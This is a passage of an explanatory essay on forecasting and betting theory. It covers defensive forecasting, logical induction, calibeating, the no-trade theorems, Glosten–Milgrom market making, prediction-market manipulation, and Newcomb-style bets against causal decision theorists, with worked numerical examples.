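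With a fixed gap of 0.01, the predictor loses about 50 on average over 10,000 rounds, and luck could easily add or subtract another 50. Randomising also works only if Reality chooses the outcome before it can see which price the coin picked. Otherwise, Skeptic again wins at least 0.50 every time. Randomising therefore doesn't help a predictor who publishes a price while someone who has bet against her can still change the result.

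In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof using game theory. If Forecaster knew the probabilities with which Reality chose each possible sequence, she could work out the true chance of every event, round it to the nearest hundredth, and be very nearly calibrated. So she has a good reply to any method of choosing outcomes, as long as she knows the method. The minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomised forecasting method does as well against every method Reality might use, even if Forecaster doesn't know which one it is.

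### Logical induction

The same idea works for mathematical statements, which are already true or false but may take years to prove. A bettor with a proof can take a sure profit from a predictor without one. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) therefore ask for protection only against bettors whose strategies a computer can work out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. *Logical Induction*, the full version of their work, gives an algorithm that provides this protection.

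Each day a market sets prices on mathematical statements, while a separate program slowly publishes theorems as it proves them. A trader is a program that produces a plan of purchases and sales every day. The plan must depend continuously on the prices. Otherwise, if a sentence were true exactly when its own price was below 50 cents, a trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price, just as Skeptic could with Reality's help.

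Exploitation again means unlimited winnings with a limited possible loss. To measure both, one values a trader's holdings under every combination of true and false statements that the theorems proved so far allow. A trader can therefore exploit the market even if none of his contracts ever pays out. Suppose he buys ten $1 contracts on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. The program later proves "A or B", although neither can ever be proved separately. His contracts are now worth at least $10 in every remaining case. If the market keeps offering the same prices, he can keep buying, and his gains have no limit.

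The algorithm that prevents this has four parts:

1. It goes through a list of all efficient traders and takes one more into account each day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget.
3. It merges the copies into a single "supertrader". The copy of trader number k with budget b has a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so all the copies together can lose at most $2.
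4. It looks for prices at which the supertrader cannot gain.

The last part extends the one-price argument to many prices. It uses a rule that raises the price of every statement the supertrader would buy and lowers the price of every statement it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the plans are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the supertrader would buy only statements that already cost $1 and sell only those that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm finds such prices only approximately, but it shrinks the error fast enough to keep the supertrader's total gains below $1.

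Suppose that one trader could exploit the market without ever being more than b dollars down. The algorithm would never need to scale down the trader's copy with budget b, so that copy's winnings would grow without limit. Since its weight is small but fixed, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total, the supertrader's winnings would also grow without limit. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

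Prices must eventually settle down, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying a statement when it was cheap and selling it when it was expensive. If efficient programs cannot predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

But the guarantee allows very large losses along the way. For the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, the argument only rules out winnings above about $6 million. A trader with more computing time than the rules allow might still exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and they have only poor bounds on how fast its prices improve.

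### Beating a forecaster with her own record

A rival who knows nothing about the weather can outscore a miscalibrated weather forecaster by studying her record. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, start by splitting the average Brier penalty into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast. Lower is better for both. Suppose it rains every second day:

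| Forecast | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75 percent before every wet day and 25 percent before every dry day separates the two perfectly, but her probabilities are wrong. A rival waits for her forecast, then gives as his own the percentage of earlier days with that same forecast on which it rained. Once she has used both numbers, he says 100 percent whenever she says 75, and 0 percent whenever she says 25. In the long run his Brier score is lower than hers by 0.0625. Foster and Hart call the method "calibeating" because this difference equals her calibration score.

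They proved that this works for any outcomes and any forecasts, even if an enemy chooses both. If the forecaster uses m different numbers, then after t days the rival's average penalty is at most

her refinement score + m(ln t + 1)/t.

If the forecaster uses only the 11 forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent, the extra term is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. If the forecaster never repeats a number, the rival has no past outcomes for that number to average and would have to group similar forecasts together.

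Under Hanson's market scoring rule with Brier's score, the rival could profit from this by moving the price from her forecast to his own. Against the forecaster who says 75 and 25 percent, he is certain to make at least 46 units in 1,000 rounds, and his winnings keep growing. Against a well-calibrated forecaster, he may slowly lose money while he estimates frequencies that she already has right.

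The forecaster can also correct herself this way before she publishes. The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, so another rival could beat them. Foster and Hart solve this with a randomised procedure that is calibrated and keeps the first forecaster's ability to tell the days apart. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) notes that a weaker, continuous kind of calibration requires no randomness. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), earlier guarantees covered the Brier and logarithmic scores, and it was unclear how far they extended to other scores.

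### Does an unexploitable forecaster know anything?

A forecaster using any of these methods can avoid being exploited without understanding the events. What a record of never being exploited proves depends on which bettors had a chance to win.

In the alternating weather, a forecaster who says 50 percent every day is calibrated, and a bettor who looks only at the price has no basis for choosing a side. A bettor who remembers yesterday's weather makes 50 cents a day. If Forecaster adds that second bettor to her combined Skeptic, she has to learn the pattern to stop him from profiting. Protection against a group of bettors therefore implies some knowledge, but only of patterns that those bettors could have kept profiting from, which her prices must reflect in the long run.

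Forecasts can look better calibrated than the true probabilities. Suppose a forecaster of fair coin tosses says 0.50 for the first toss, then says 1 whenever the previous toss was heads and 0 whenever it was tails. Her errors cancel, so their sum is never more than 0.5 from zero. If she had correctly said 0.50 every time, the sum would typically be about 50 away from zero after 10,000 tosses. Vovk found that his algorithm has a similar advantage over the true probabilities. He has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, but he could not say in general what makes them better.

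In the coin example, the forecaster who repeats the last result prices a $1 bet on heads at either $0 or $1. Anyone can buy when the price is $0 and sell when it is $1, for an average profit of 50 cents a toss. Her average Brier penalty is also 0.50, compared with 0.25 for forecasting the true probabilities.

Stricter tests do not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will nearly always pass. He showed that someone who knows only how the test works can pass it just as reliably. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because such a forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

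One way around the theorem is to use a test that an ignorant forecaster would need a lot of computation to pass. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test for outcomes that may encode a large number followed by its factors. It fails any forecaster who gives a low probability to the correct factors when they appear. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which probably takes an ordinary computer far longer than running the test. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

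Comparing forecasters is more promising. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify the informed one within a fixed time. But Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found that when neither knows the truth, both can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. A good score on its own also doesn't show that a forecaster knows the true probabilities. An average Brier penalty of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on fair coin tosses, but where it rains every second day, a forecaster could get the same penalty by saying 50% every day, without noticing the pattern.

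## What a predictor should infer from an offered bet

In defensive forecasting, the predictor sees every bettor's plan before she names a price. Most predictors name a price before they know who wants to bet, so they have to work out what each offer reveals about the event. Frank Ramsey noticed this difficulty in 1926. He thought the sound way to measure someone's belief was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds he would accept, but he warned that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion." Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, quotes a similar remark by the statistician John Hartigan, who imagined someone announcing a 0.95 chance of rain in a room full of meteorologists. They all rush to bet with him, which would make almost anyone reconsider.

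How far a predictor should change her estimate when offered a bet depends on who makes such offers. *Bets and updating* (Rischel, 2019) describes a predictor who gives each of two candidates a 50 percent chance of winning tomorrow's election. A stranger offers to pay her $20 if the first candidate wins, in return for $10 if the second wins. By her own estimate, the bet is worth $5 to her on average. But a stranger who proposes a large bet probably has some information, so she should be warier of the same offer at a thousand times the stakes.

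Suppose a share ν of the people who make such offers know the result and always give her the losing side, while the rest choose a side at random. After receiving the offer, she should put the first candidate's chance of winning at (1 − ν)/2. If a tenth of the people making offers know the result, this chance is 0.45 and she should still accept. On average, she breaks even if a third know it and loses $2.50 if half do.

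### Why two rational people would refuse to bet

The stranger has to reason the same way about her. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot end up with different ones for an event if their new probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied this kind of reasoning to trade. They assume that:

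- nobody has any reason to trade before the private information arrives, such as a need for insurance;
- people agree on how to interpret each piece of information, even if they disagree about the event;
- nobody enjoys risk;
- it is common knowledge that everyone involved is willing to make the trade.

Under these conditions, private information never gives people who dislike risk a reason to trade. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

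Milgrom and Stokey illustrate it with a $1 bet, which Ann wins if an event happens and Bob wins if it doesn't. There are five possible situations, and each of them has only partial information about which one they are in:

| Situation | Probability of this situation and the event | Probability of this situation without the event | Ann knows it is | Bob knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
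| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In situation 3, Ann and Bob each give themselves a two-thirds chance of winning, so they both accept if they consider only their own information. Thinking one step ahead doesn't help Ann, because she can see that Bob's information would make him accept in both situation 3 and situation 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

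Further reasoning removes the bet:

1. Bob refuses in situation 1, where he knows that the event has an 80 percent chance.
2. So if Ann knows it is 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2, where her chance is only 25 percent. She refuses.
3. In the same way, Ann refuses in situation 5, so Bob refuses when he knows it is 4 or 5.
4. So if Ann knows it is 3 or 4 and Bob accepts, it must be 3, where her chance is exactly half. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she refuses here too.

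In 1983, James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos studied a betting game in which two people decide at the same time and the bet takes effect only if both accept. If the bettors share the same starting probabilities, neither can expect to gain. One person's winnings are the other's losses, so their average winnings add up to zero. A bettor who correctly anticipates when the other will accept could always refuse and earn zero, so neither average can be negative and both must be zero.

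### Why people bet all the same

Real bettors often break these assumptions. Some want insurance, like a farmer who bets on a bad harvest, and others enjoy gambling. Many probably stop after the first step or two of Ann's reasoning. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further assumptions hidden in Aumann's proof. For example, it has to be common knowledge which starting probabilities the two people share and that both revise them by the standard rule. Two strangers are unlikely to satisfy these conditions.

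People may also disagree from the start, but a small disagreement is not always enough to make them bet. In one of Morris's models, two people with different starting opinions each receive a private clue of varying strength. They bet only if one person's starting odds on the event are more than four times the other's. Someone who starts at 0.60 will never bet with someone who starts at 0.40, whatever their clues or the price. If they start at 0.75 and 0.25 and the price is 0.50, each accepts when his own clue favours his side. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2012) similarly conclude in *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* that traders who each overrate their own information trade only if they disagree enough.

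In another of Morris's examples, a buyer accepts a bet at one price but refuses it at a lower one. The buyer initially gives the event a probability of 5/6, and the seller gives it 1/2. Each receives a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time. The buyer's clue is bad, which lowers his estimate to 0.714. At a price of 0.70, the seller would sell even after a good clue, because that would raise her estimate only to 0.667. He therefore learns nothing from her willingness to sell, and he buys. At 0.60, she would sell only after a bad clue, so her willingness to sell lowers his estimate to 0.556, and he refuses.

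Someone who fears better-informed opponents may buy at 0.45 and sell at 0.55 but do neither at 0.50. Her beliefs can still obey the laws of probability. Dutch book arguments assume that she will trade either way at a single price, but the risk that her opponent knows more is a good reason not to.

Some people are just as cautious when nobody could be exploiting them. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture, even though they can choose which colour to bet on. Morris suggests that they are following a habit that protects them in most other situations.

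### A market maker that builds the bet into its price

A market maker can't protect itself by refusing suspicious offers. It can survive only if its losses to customers with information are smaller than its gains from customers who trade for other reasons. This is the main point of a 1971 article published under the name Walter Bagehot, quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022). Glosten and Milgrom (1985) turned the idea into a model in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. In their model, the gap between the buying and selling prices compensates for adverse selection, even if the market maker doesn't mind risk and makes no profit on average.

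*Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) describes a simple version of this problem. A share ν of the customers know whether the event will happen and trade accordingly, while the rest buy or sell one contract at random. The market maker knows ν but can't tell the customers apart. Before each trade, she works out the probability she would give the event if the next customer bought, and uses it as her selling price. Her buying price is the probability she would give the event if the customer sold.

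Suppose that her starting probability is 0.50 and a fifth of the customers are informed. If the event is going to happen, 60 percent of customers buy: all the informed ones and half the others. If it isn't, only 40 percent buy. A purchase therefore raises her probability to

(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60,

and a sale lowers it to 0.40. She sells at 60 cents and buys at 40. If the event happens, 100 typical customers who each trade at these opening prices have the following results:

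| Customers | Number | Profit each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed buyers | 20 | +$0.40 | +$8 |
| Uninformed buyers | 40 | +$0.40 | +$16 |
| Uninformed sellers | 40 | −$0.60 | −$24 |

The totals add up to zero, so the market maker breaks even. The informed customers gain $8, and the uninformed customers together lose $8, an average of 10 cents each. The result is the same if the event does not happen. In this model, informed bettors profit at the expense of uninformed bettors, not at the expense of a predictor who updates correctly.

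If she ignored the trades and bought and sold at 50 cents, she would break even with uninformed customers and lose 50 cents to every informed customer, or $10 in all. If she thought only a tenth of customers were informed, she would quote 55 and 45 cents and lose $5. She therefore needs a good estimate of how many customers know more than she does.

She also learns from each trade. Every purchase multiplies her odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by (1 + ν)/(1 − ν), which is 1.5 here, and every sale divides them by 1.5. If the event is going to happen, purchases outnumber sales by about 20 in every 100 trades, which is enough to raise her price above 0.999. Once the price is close to the truth, informed traders can gain little more. Touzo and colleagues proved a limit on the total they can expect to gain, however long trading lasts. The limit is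 about $2.85 in this example. If only 2 percent of customers were informed, it would be about $34, because the price would take much longer to approach the truth.

### Why some profit must remain

If every customer were informed, the market maker would have to sell at $1 and buy at $0, and nobody could profit from trading. Milgrom and Stokey similarly conclude that private information is worth nothing to the person who has it, because any attempt to use it changes the price. They also ask how prices come to reflect information if the people who have it don't trade. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they never really answer this question, because they assume that everyone can calculate the right price.

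In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to collect. If prices did, nobody could recover the cost of collecting it, so nobody would collect it. People who do the research must therefore be able to profit enough from it to cover its cost.

An informed customer gains (1 − ν)/2 from a single trade, where ν is the fraction of customers who are informed, so his profit falls as more people become informed. If finding out the answer costs 40 cents, people will pay for it until a fifth of customers are informed, and the first purchase will raise the market maker's price only to 0.60. If the cost falls to 10 cents, four-fifths will be informed and the first purchase will raise the price to 0.90. But the uninformed would then lose an average of 40 cents a trade, and many of them might leave.

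### Learning from trades or following a fixed rule

Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule adjusts the price in response to trades without using an estimate of who is informed. With b set at about 2.47, each purchase of one contract multiplies its odds by 1.5, so the same trades would produce the same probabilities as in the example above. But the price rises during the purchase, so a contract that moves it from 0.50 to 0.60 costs about 55 cents, while the Glosten–Milgrom market maker charges the full 60.

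She breaks even on average, while the operator of the scoring rule loses b ln 2, or $1.71, by the time the price reaches the truth. In return, the operator gets information that she would miss. A trader who thinks the probability is 0.58 won't pay her 60 cents for a contract, but under the scoring rule he can buy part of a contract and move the price to 0.58. The operator also doesn't need to know how many customers are informed.

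*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) tested a more flexible learning program against the scoring rule. The program quotes a wide gap between its buying and selling prices when its estimate is uncertain, and narrows the gap as it learns. Earlier programs of this type became overconfident after a long calm period and hardly reacted to new trades, so when news broke, informed traders could keep buying at close to the old price. The new program checks whether recent trades would be more likely under a less certain estimate, and if so, it increases its uncertainty.

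In one set of experiments, people watched a point move randomly across a screen and bet on its horizontal and vertical movements in two separate markets. A learning program set the prices in one market, and a scoring rule set them in the other. When the two offered similar trading conditions, the learning program could keep its prices steadier and lose less money than the scoring rule. But only the scoring rule guarantees a limit on its loss, so an operator who can't afford a rare large loss should probably prefer it.

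### Bets meant to mislead

The bettors discussed so far wanted only to win, but someone who wants to change the forecast may be happy to lose money. Rischel points out that a predictor who adopts the other side's odds whenever she is offered a five-cent bet, and then refuses the bet, is hard to exploit but very easy to fool. Offers can't mislead a predictor who ignores them, but anyone with better information can keep taking her money.

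Rischel sharpens the conflict with two superintelligences that can predict both the election and the predictor's reaction. One mainly wants money, and the other mainly wants her to believe something false. If she accepts an offer, it probably came from the first, and she will lose. If she changes her mind instead, it probably came from the second, and she will be further from the truth. It seems she should do neither, and so refuse a bet she still thinks is very good.

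The Glosten–Milgrom market maker's rule is a reasonable compromise against ordinary opponents. A manipulator who knows nothing about the event and wants to push her price from 0.50 to above 0.90 must buy six contracts in a row, which takes the price to 0.92 and costs him about $4.70. If the event really has an even chance, the contracts are worth $3.00, so he has paid $1.70 to mislead anyone who relies on the price. If the event is not going to happen, later customers will sell more often than they buy and bring the price back to 0.50 after about 30 trades on average, so the protection depends on other people continuing to trade.

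*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can even make prices more accurate by attracting those other people. It builds on *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985). In the simplest version of Kyle's model, one insider knows a contract's value, "noise traders" place random orders, and a market maker sees only the total of all orders. The insider's expected profit is half the typical size of the random orders multiplied by the typical uncertainty about the value. If the random orders typically total 100 contracts and the typical uncertainty is 20 cents per contract, the insider expects to make $10.

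If the random orders double in size, he can hide an order twice as large among them and expects to make $20. The price is as accurate as before, because his order and the random orders have grown in proportion. But the larger profit gives traders a reason to do more research, which can make the price more accurate.

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from it. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for the push they expect from him, so his average target has no effect. The part they can't predict works like extra noise, which makes informed trading more profitable and leads people to put more effort into becoming informed.

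This mechanism depends on several conditions. Hanson and Oprea's earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders don't mind risk and can choose how much effort to put into research. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* adds that almost anyone must be able to trade and that people must know manipulators are present. Kyle, Ou-Yang and Wei's *A Model of Portfolio Delegation and Strategic Trading* finds that extra noise makes prices less informative if the informed trader is relatively averse to risk. The mechanism doesn't help a predictor who receives offers from a single manipulator when no one else can bet against that manipulator.

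Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that determined manipulators with enough money could mislead people who relied on prices in laboratory markets. But *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which managers who suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they lost trust in the market, even when nobody was manipulating it.

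## Bets with someone who predicts your own choice

A predictor can also offer someone a bet on what that person is about to do. If she has studied him closely, she may know more about what he will do than he does, even though he controls it. Philosophers usually discuss this through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. He may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is rarely wrong has already put the million in the closed box if, and only if, she expected him to take that box alone. Under evidential decision theory, he considers what each choice would be evidence of. He takes only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Under causal decision theory, he considers only what his choice can cause. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in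 *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that, on this view, it is too late to change what is in the closed box, so he should take both and gain an extra $1,000.

People who take both boxes usually leave with less, but they don't lose any money of their own. They can say the predictor gave them worse boxes to choose from. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses how a predictor could realistically become accurate, and still defends taking both. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where a causal reasoner hands over money he could have kept.

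### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers a buyer two closed boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe she is right 75 percent of the time.

A box the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly, so it holds $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it, so she makes an average of $0.25 per sale. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory recognizes this and doesn't buy.

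A causal buyer reasons that his choice can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he values each box by what he believed before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy nothing. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Together these make

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

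so at least one box has a 50 percent chance or better of holding $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the seller expected him to buy box 1, a 30 percent chance that she expected box 2, and a 10 percent chance that she expected neither. He then values box 2 at $2.10. But once he has paid for it, he realises that she probably predicted his choice, and he values it at 75 cents. Buying a box is like buying three $1 contracts on the seller being wrong, at 33 cents each. He thinks each contract is worth at least 50 cents, but it is worth 25.

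With $3 prizes, the seller profits only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time, but a less accurate seller can offer smaller prizes. If she is right 55 percent of the time and the prize is $2.10, at least one box looks worth $1.05 or more to the buyer, while the box he buys holds 94.5 cents on average. A seller with any accuracy above 50 percent can profit if she sets the right prize. Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

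The seller would profit even if she knew no more than the buyer about what is in the boxes, so this isn't ordinary adverse selection. For example, a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her closed.

The buyer loses money only on average, but adding an earlier choice can make the loss certain. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that this will cost him $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers, but he can't bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday. An evidential reasoner who expected to reason causally on Tuesday would also pay.

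### Can the buyer avoid the loss?

The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller has filled one box and can't foresee the toss, he finds $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never gives him a reason to prefer the coin. He would consider it only if both boxes looked equally good, and then he might just as well take the first in alphabetical order. The seller can also punish him by emptying both boxes when she sees him toss a coin, in which case he will choose without one and lose money as before. Leaving the boxes empty when she only predicts a toss may not work, because a buyer who suspects this will keep his dollar.

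Some causal decision theorists accept only "ratifiable" choices, which still look best to someone who knows he will make them. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he knows he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he knows he will buy neither, both probably contain money and he would rather buy one. Choosing by an unpredictable coin toss is ratifiable, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty when she expects a coin toss.

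In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz argues that the buyer should judge his options by what he believes at the moment of choice. He then can't settle on any option and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, it works like a free coin toss. He makes money on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than the evidential buyer. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may still be better than buying a box, or that rationality may give no answer.

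Schwarz seems right that buying a box is a mistake, but a predictable buyer needs a clear reason to decline. A computer program that makes no random choices is completely predictable to anyone who can run a copy of it.

The buyer could also decide on Tuesday to follow the plan he would have chosen on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel. It doesn't help in the original game, which has no earlier choice. It can also let a trivial earlier decision change what someone should do. In Newcomb's problem, someone who decides whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor studies him should then take one box instead of two, because he would follow the plan he would have chosen at that earlier moment.

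The buyer does better to be cautious. He can consider both the possibility that box 1 is probably empty and the possibility that box 2 is probably empty, and judge each box by whichever is worse for it. Neither box then looks worth $1, so he keeps his money, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* defends a similar answer based on risk aversion, but treats how causal reasoners should handle purely unstable choices as an open problem.

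In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices in which evidential reasoners predictably do worse than causal reasoners, and notes that similar cases exist for almost any pair of theories. But the Adversarial Offer seems more worrying than most of these cases, because the seller makes money by setting it up.

### Learning that you are predictable

Stuart Armstrong devised a repeated game to show why a causal reasoner might not learn to stop betting, even after repeated losses. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If the predictor foresaw his number, he loses 1 point and plays again. If she didn't, he gains 3 points and the game ends. Whatever he thinks she predicted, at least one number has, by his estimate, at least a 50% chance of not being her prediction. Another round therefore looks worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point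 to him.

Against a perfect predictor, the bettor loses a point every round. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the bettor plays ten rounds on average and loses 6 points in total. If she is right 75 percent of the time, he breaks even.

The player can learn from experience that the predictor is accurate, but this doesn't give him a reason to stop playing. When he leans towards "zero", he expects her to have predicted it, so "one" looks better.

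The argument assumes that he counts only the current round. If he expects to keep playing against the 90 percent predictor until he wins, a wrong guess loses him 1 point now and an average of 6 later. If he also thinks both predictions are equally likely, another round looks worth −2, and he should leave. But if he expects to leave after the next round anyway, that round looks worth +1 again, so he can keep playing while always planning to stop after one more round.

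### Hidden and published predictions

The Adversarial Offer works only because the prediction is hidden from the buyer. If the boxes were made of glass, he would always buy one that held $3, which would make him $2 and prove the seller's prediction wrong. For example, if she had predicted that he would buy box 1, he would see $3 in box 2 and buy that instead. If she had predicted that he would buy nothing, he would see $3 in both boxes and buy either.

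| Arrangement | Seller's average profit on a sale |
|---|---|
| She fills the boxes after seeing his choice | +$1.00 |
| Hidden prediction, right 75 percent of the time | +$0.25 |
| Hidden prediction, right 50 percent of the time | −$0.50 |
| Published prediction | −$2.00 |

The advantage goes to whoever knows the other's move before choosing. A seller with an accurate hidden prediction is in nearly the same position as if she filled the boxes after the buyer chose. Publishing the prediction gives the buyer the advantage, just as a forecaster loses to an opponent who sees her price and controls the outcome.

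*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and the situation. In one simple case where prediction fails, the agent always does the opposite of the published prediction. The predictor may still know what the agent will do after each possible announcement, but no announcement will be correct.

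Revealing a prediction doesn't always help the chooser. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million in one box only if she expects the chooser to leave the other box behind after seeing the million. Someone who would take both boxes therefore finds no million. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that even an evidential reasoner takes both boxes once he can see inside them, although he would have paid beforehand to commit himself to taking only one.

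In the philosopher Arif Ahmed's puzzle "Dicing with Death", Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will wait for him there. For a small fee, the traveller can let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't foresee the result. Paying gives him an even chance of survival instead of almost none. But a causal reasoner who is undecided already thinks each city has an even chance of being safe, so he sees no reason to pay.

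Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* compares the two theories under different assumptions about what Death can foresee. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the average results are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal traveller who stays undecided | Evidential traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
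| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection relies on the third row. Schwarz replies that staying undecided isn't a stable choice there, because the traveller knows it would be fatal. No choice is stable, but paying for the coin is the best available. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead uses the puzzle to argue for replacing causal decision theory with "functional decision theory", in which a chooser also considers how his way of deciding affects what an accurate predictor would have foreseen.

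In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu doubts that Death could foresee how indecision ends but not how a coin lands. He also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of penalties. The kicker has a device that randomises the direction of the ball but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker until the last moment, the device raises the chance of scoring to one half. If the goalkeeper instead picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the device scars the kicker without improving the chance of scoring.

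The second conclusion is hard to accept if the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of penalties even with his eyes closed. Kickers who used the device would score half the time, while those who didn't would score once in a hundred attempts. Lu concedes that causal reasoners would do badly against Death, but blames the strange situation rather than their reasoning.

Ahmed also designed a bet that needs no human predictor. In "Betting on the Past", someone must choose between two bets on P, the statement that the past state of the world was such as to cause him to take the second bet now:

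| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$10 | −$1 |
| Second bet | +$1 | −$10 |

If the past determines his choice, he loses $1 by taking the first bet and wins $1 by taking the second. But he can't change the past, and the first bet pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so a causal reasoner takes it and loses $1. In the preface to *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed describes his argument as largely a collection of schemes for taking money from people who give causal beliefs a special role in decisions.

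Adam Elga later built a proof from two similar choices. In the first, a person bets on whether a set of deterministic laws is true, raising his hand to bet that it is. In the second, raising his hand is equivalent to taking one box, and the prize depends on whether the past and those laws together imply that he raises it. Someone who trusts the laws and reasons causally wants to raise his hand only in the first case. Elga proved that no single set of starting probabilities can justify both choices, assuming the person rules out acts that contradict the laws and the past. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that the person need not use the same probabilities in both cases, because his probabilities change as he deliberates.

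### Probabilities for your own acts

If the buyer trusts the seller's predictions, the probabilities he assigns to what she predicted also give him probabilities for his own choice. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that he can use such probabilities while he is still deciding, a view Levi sums up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

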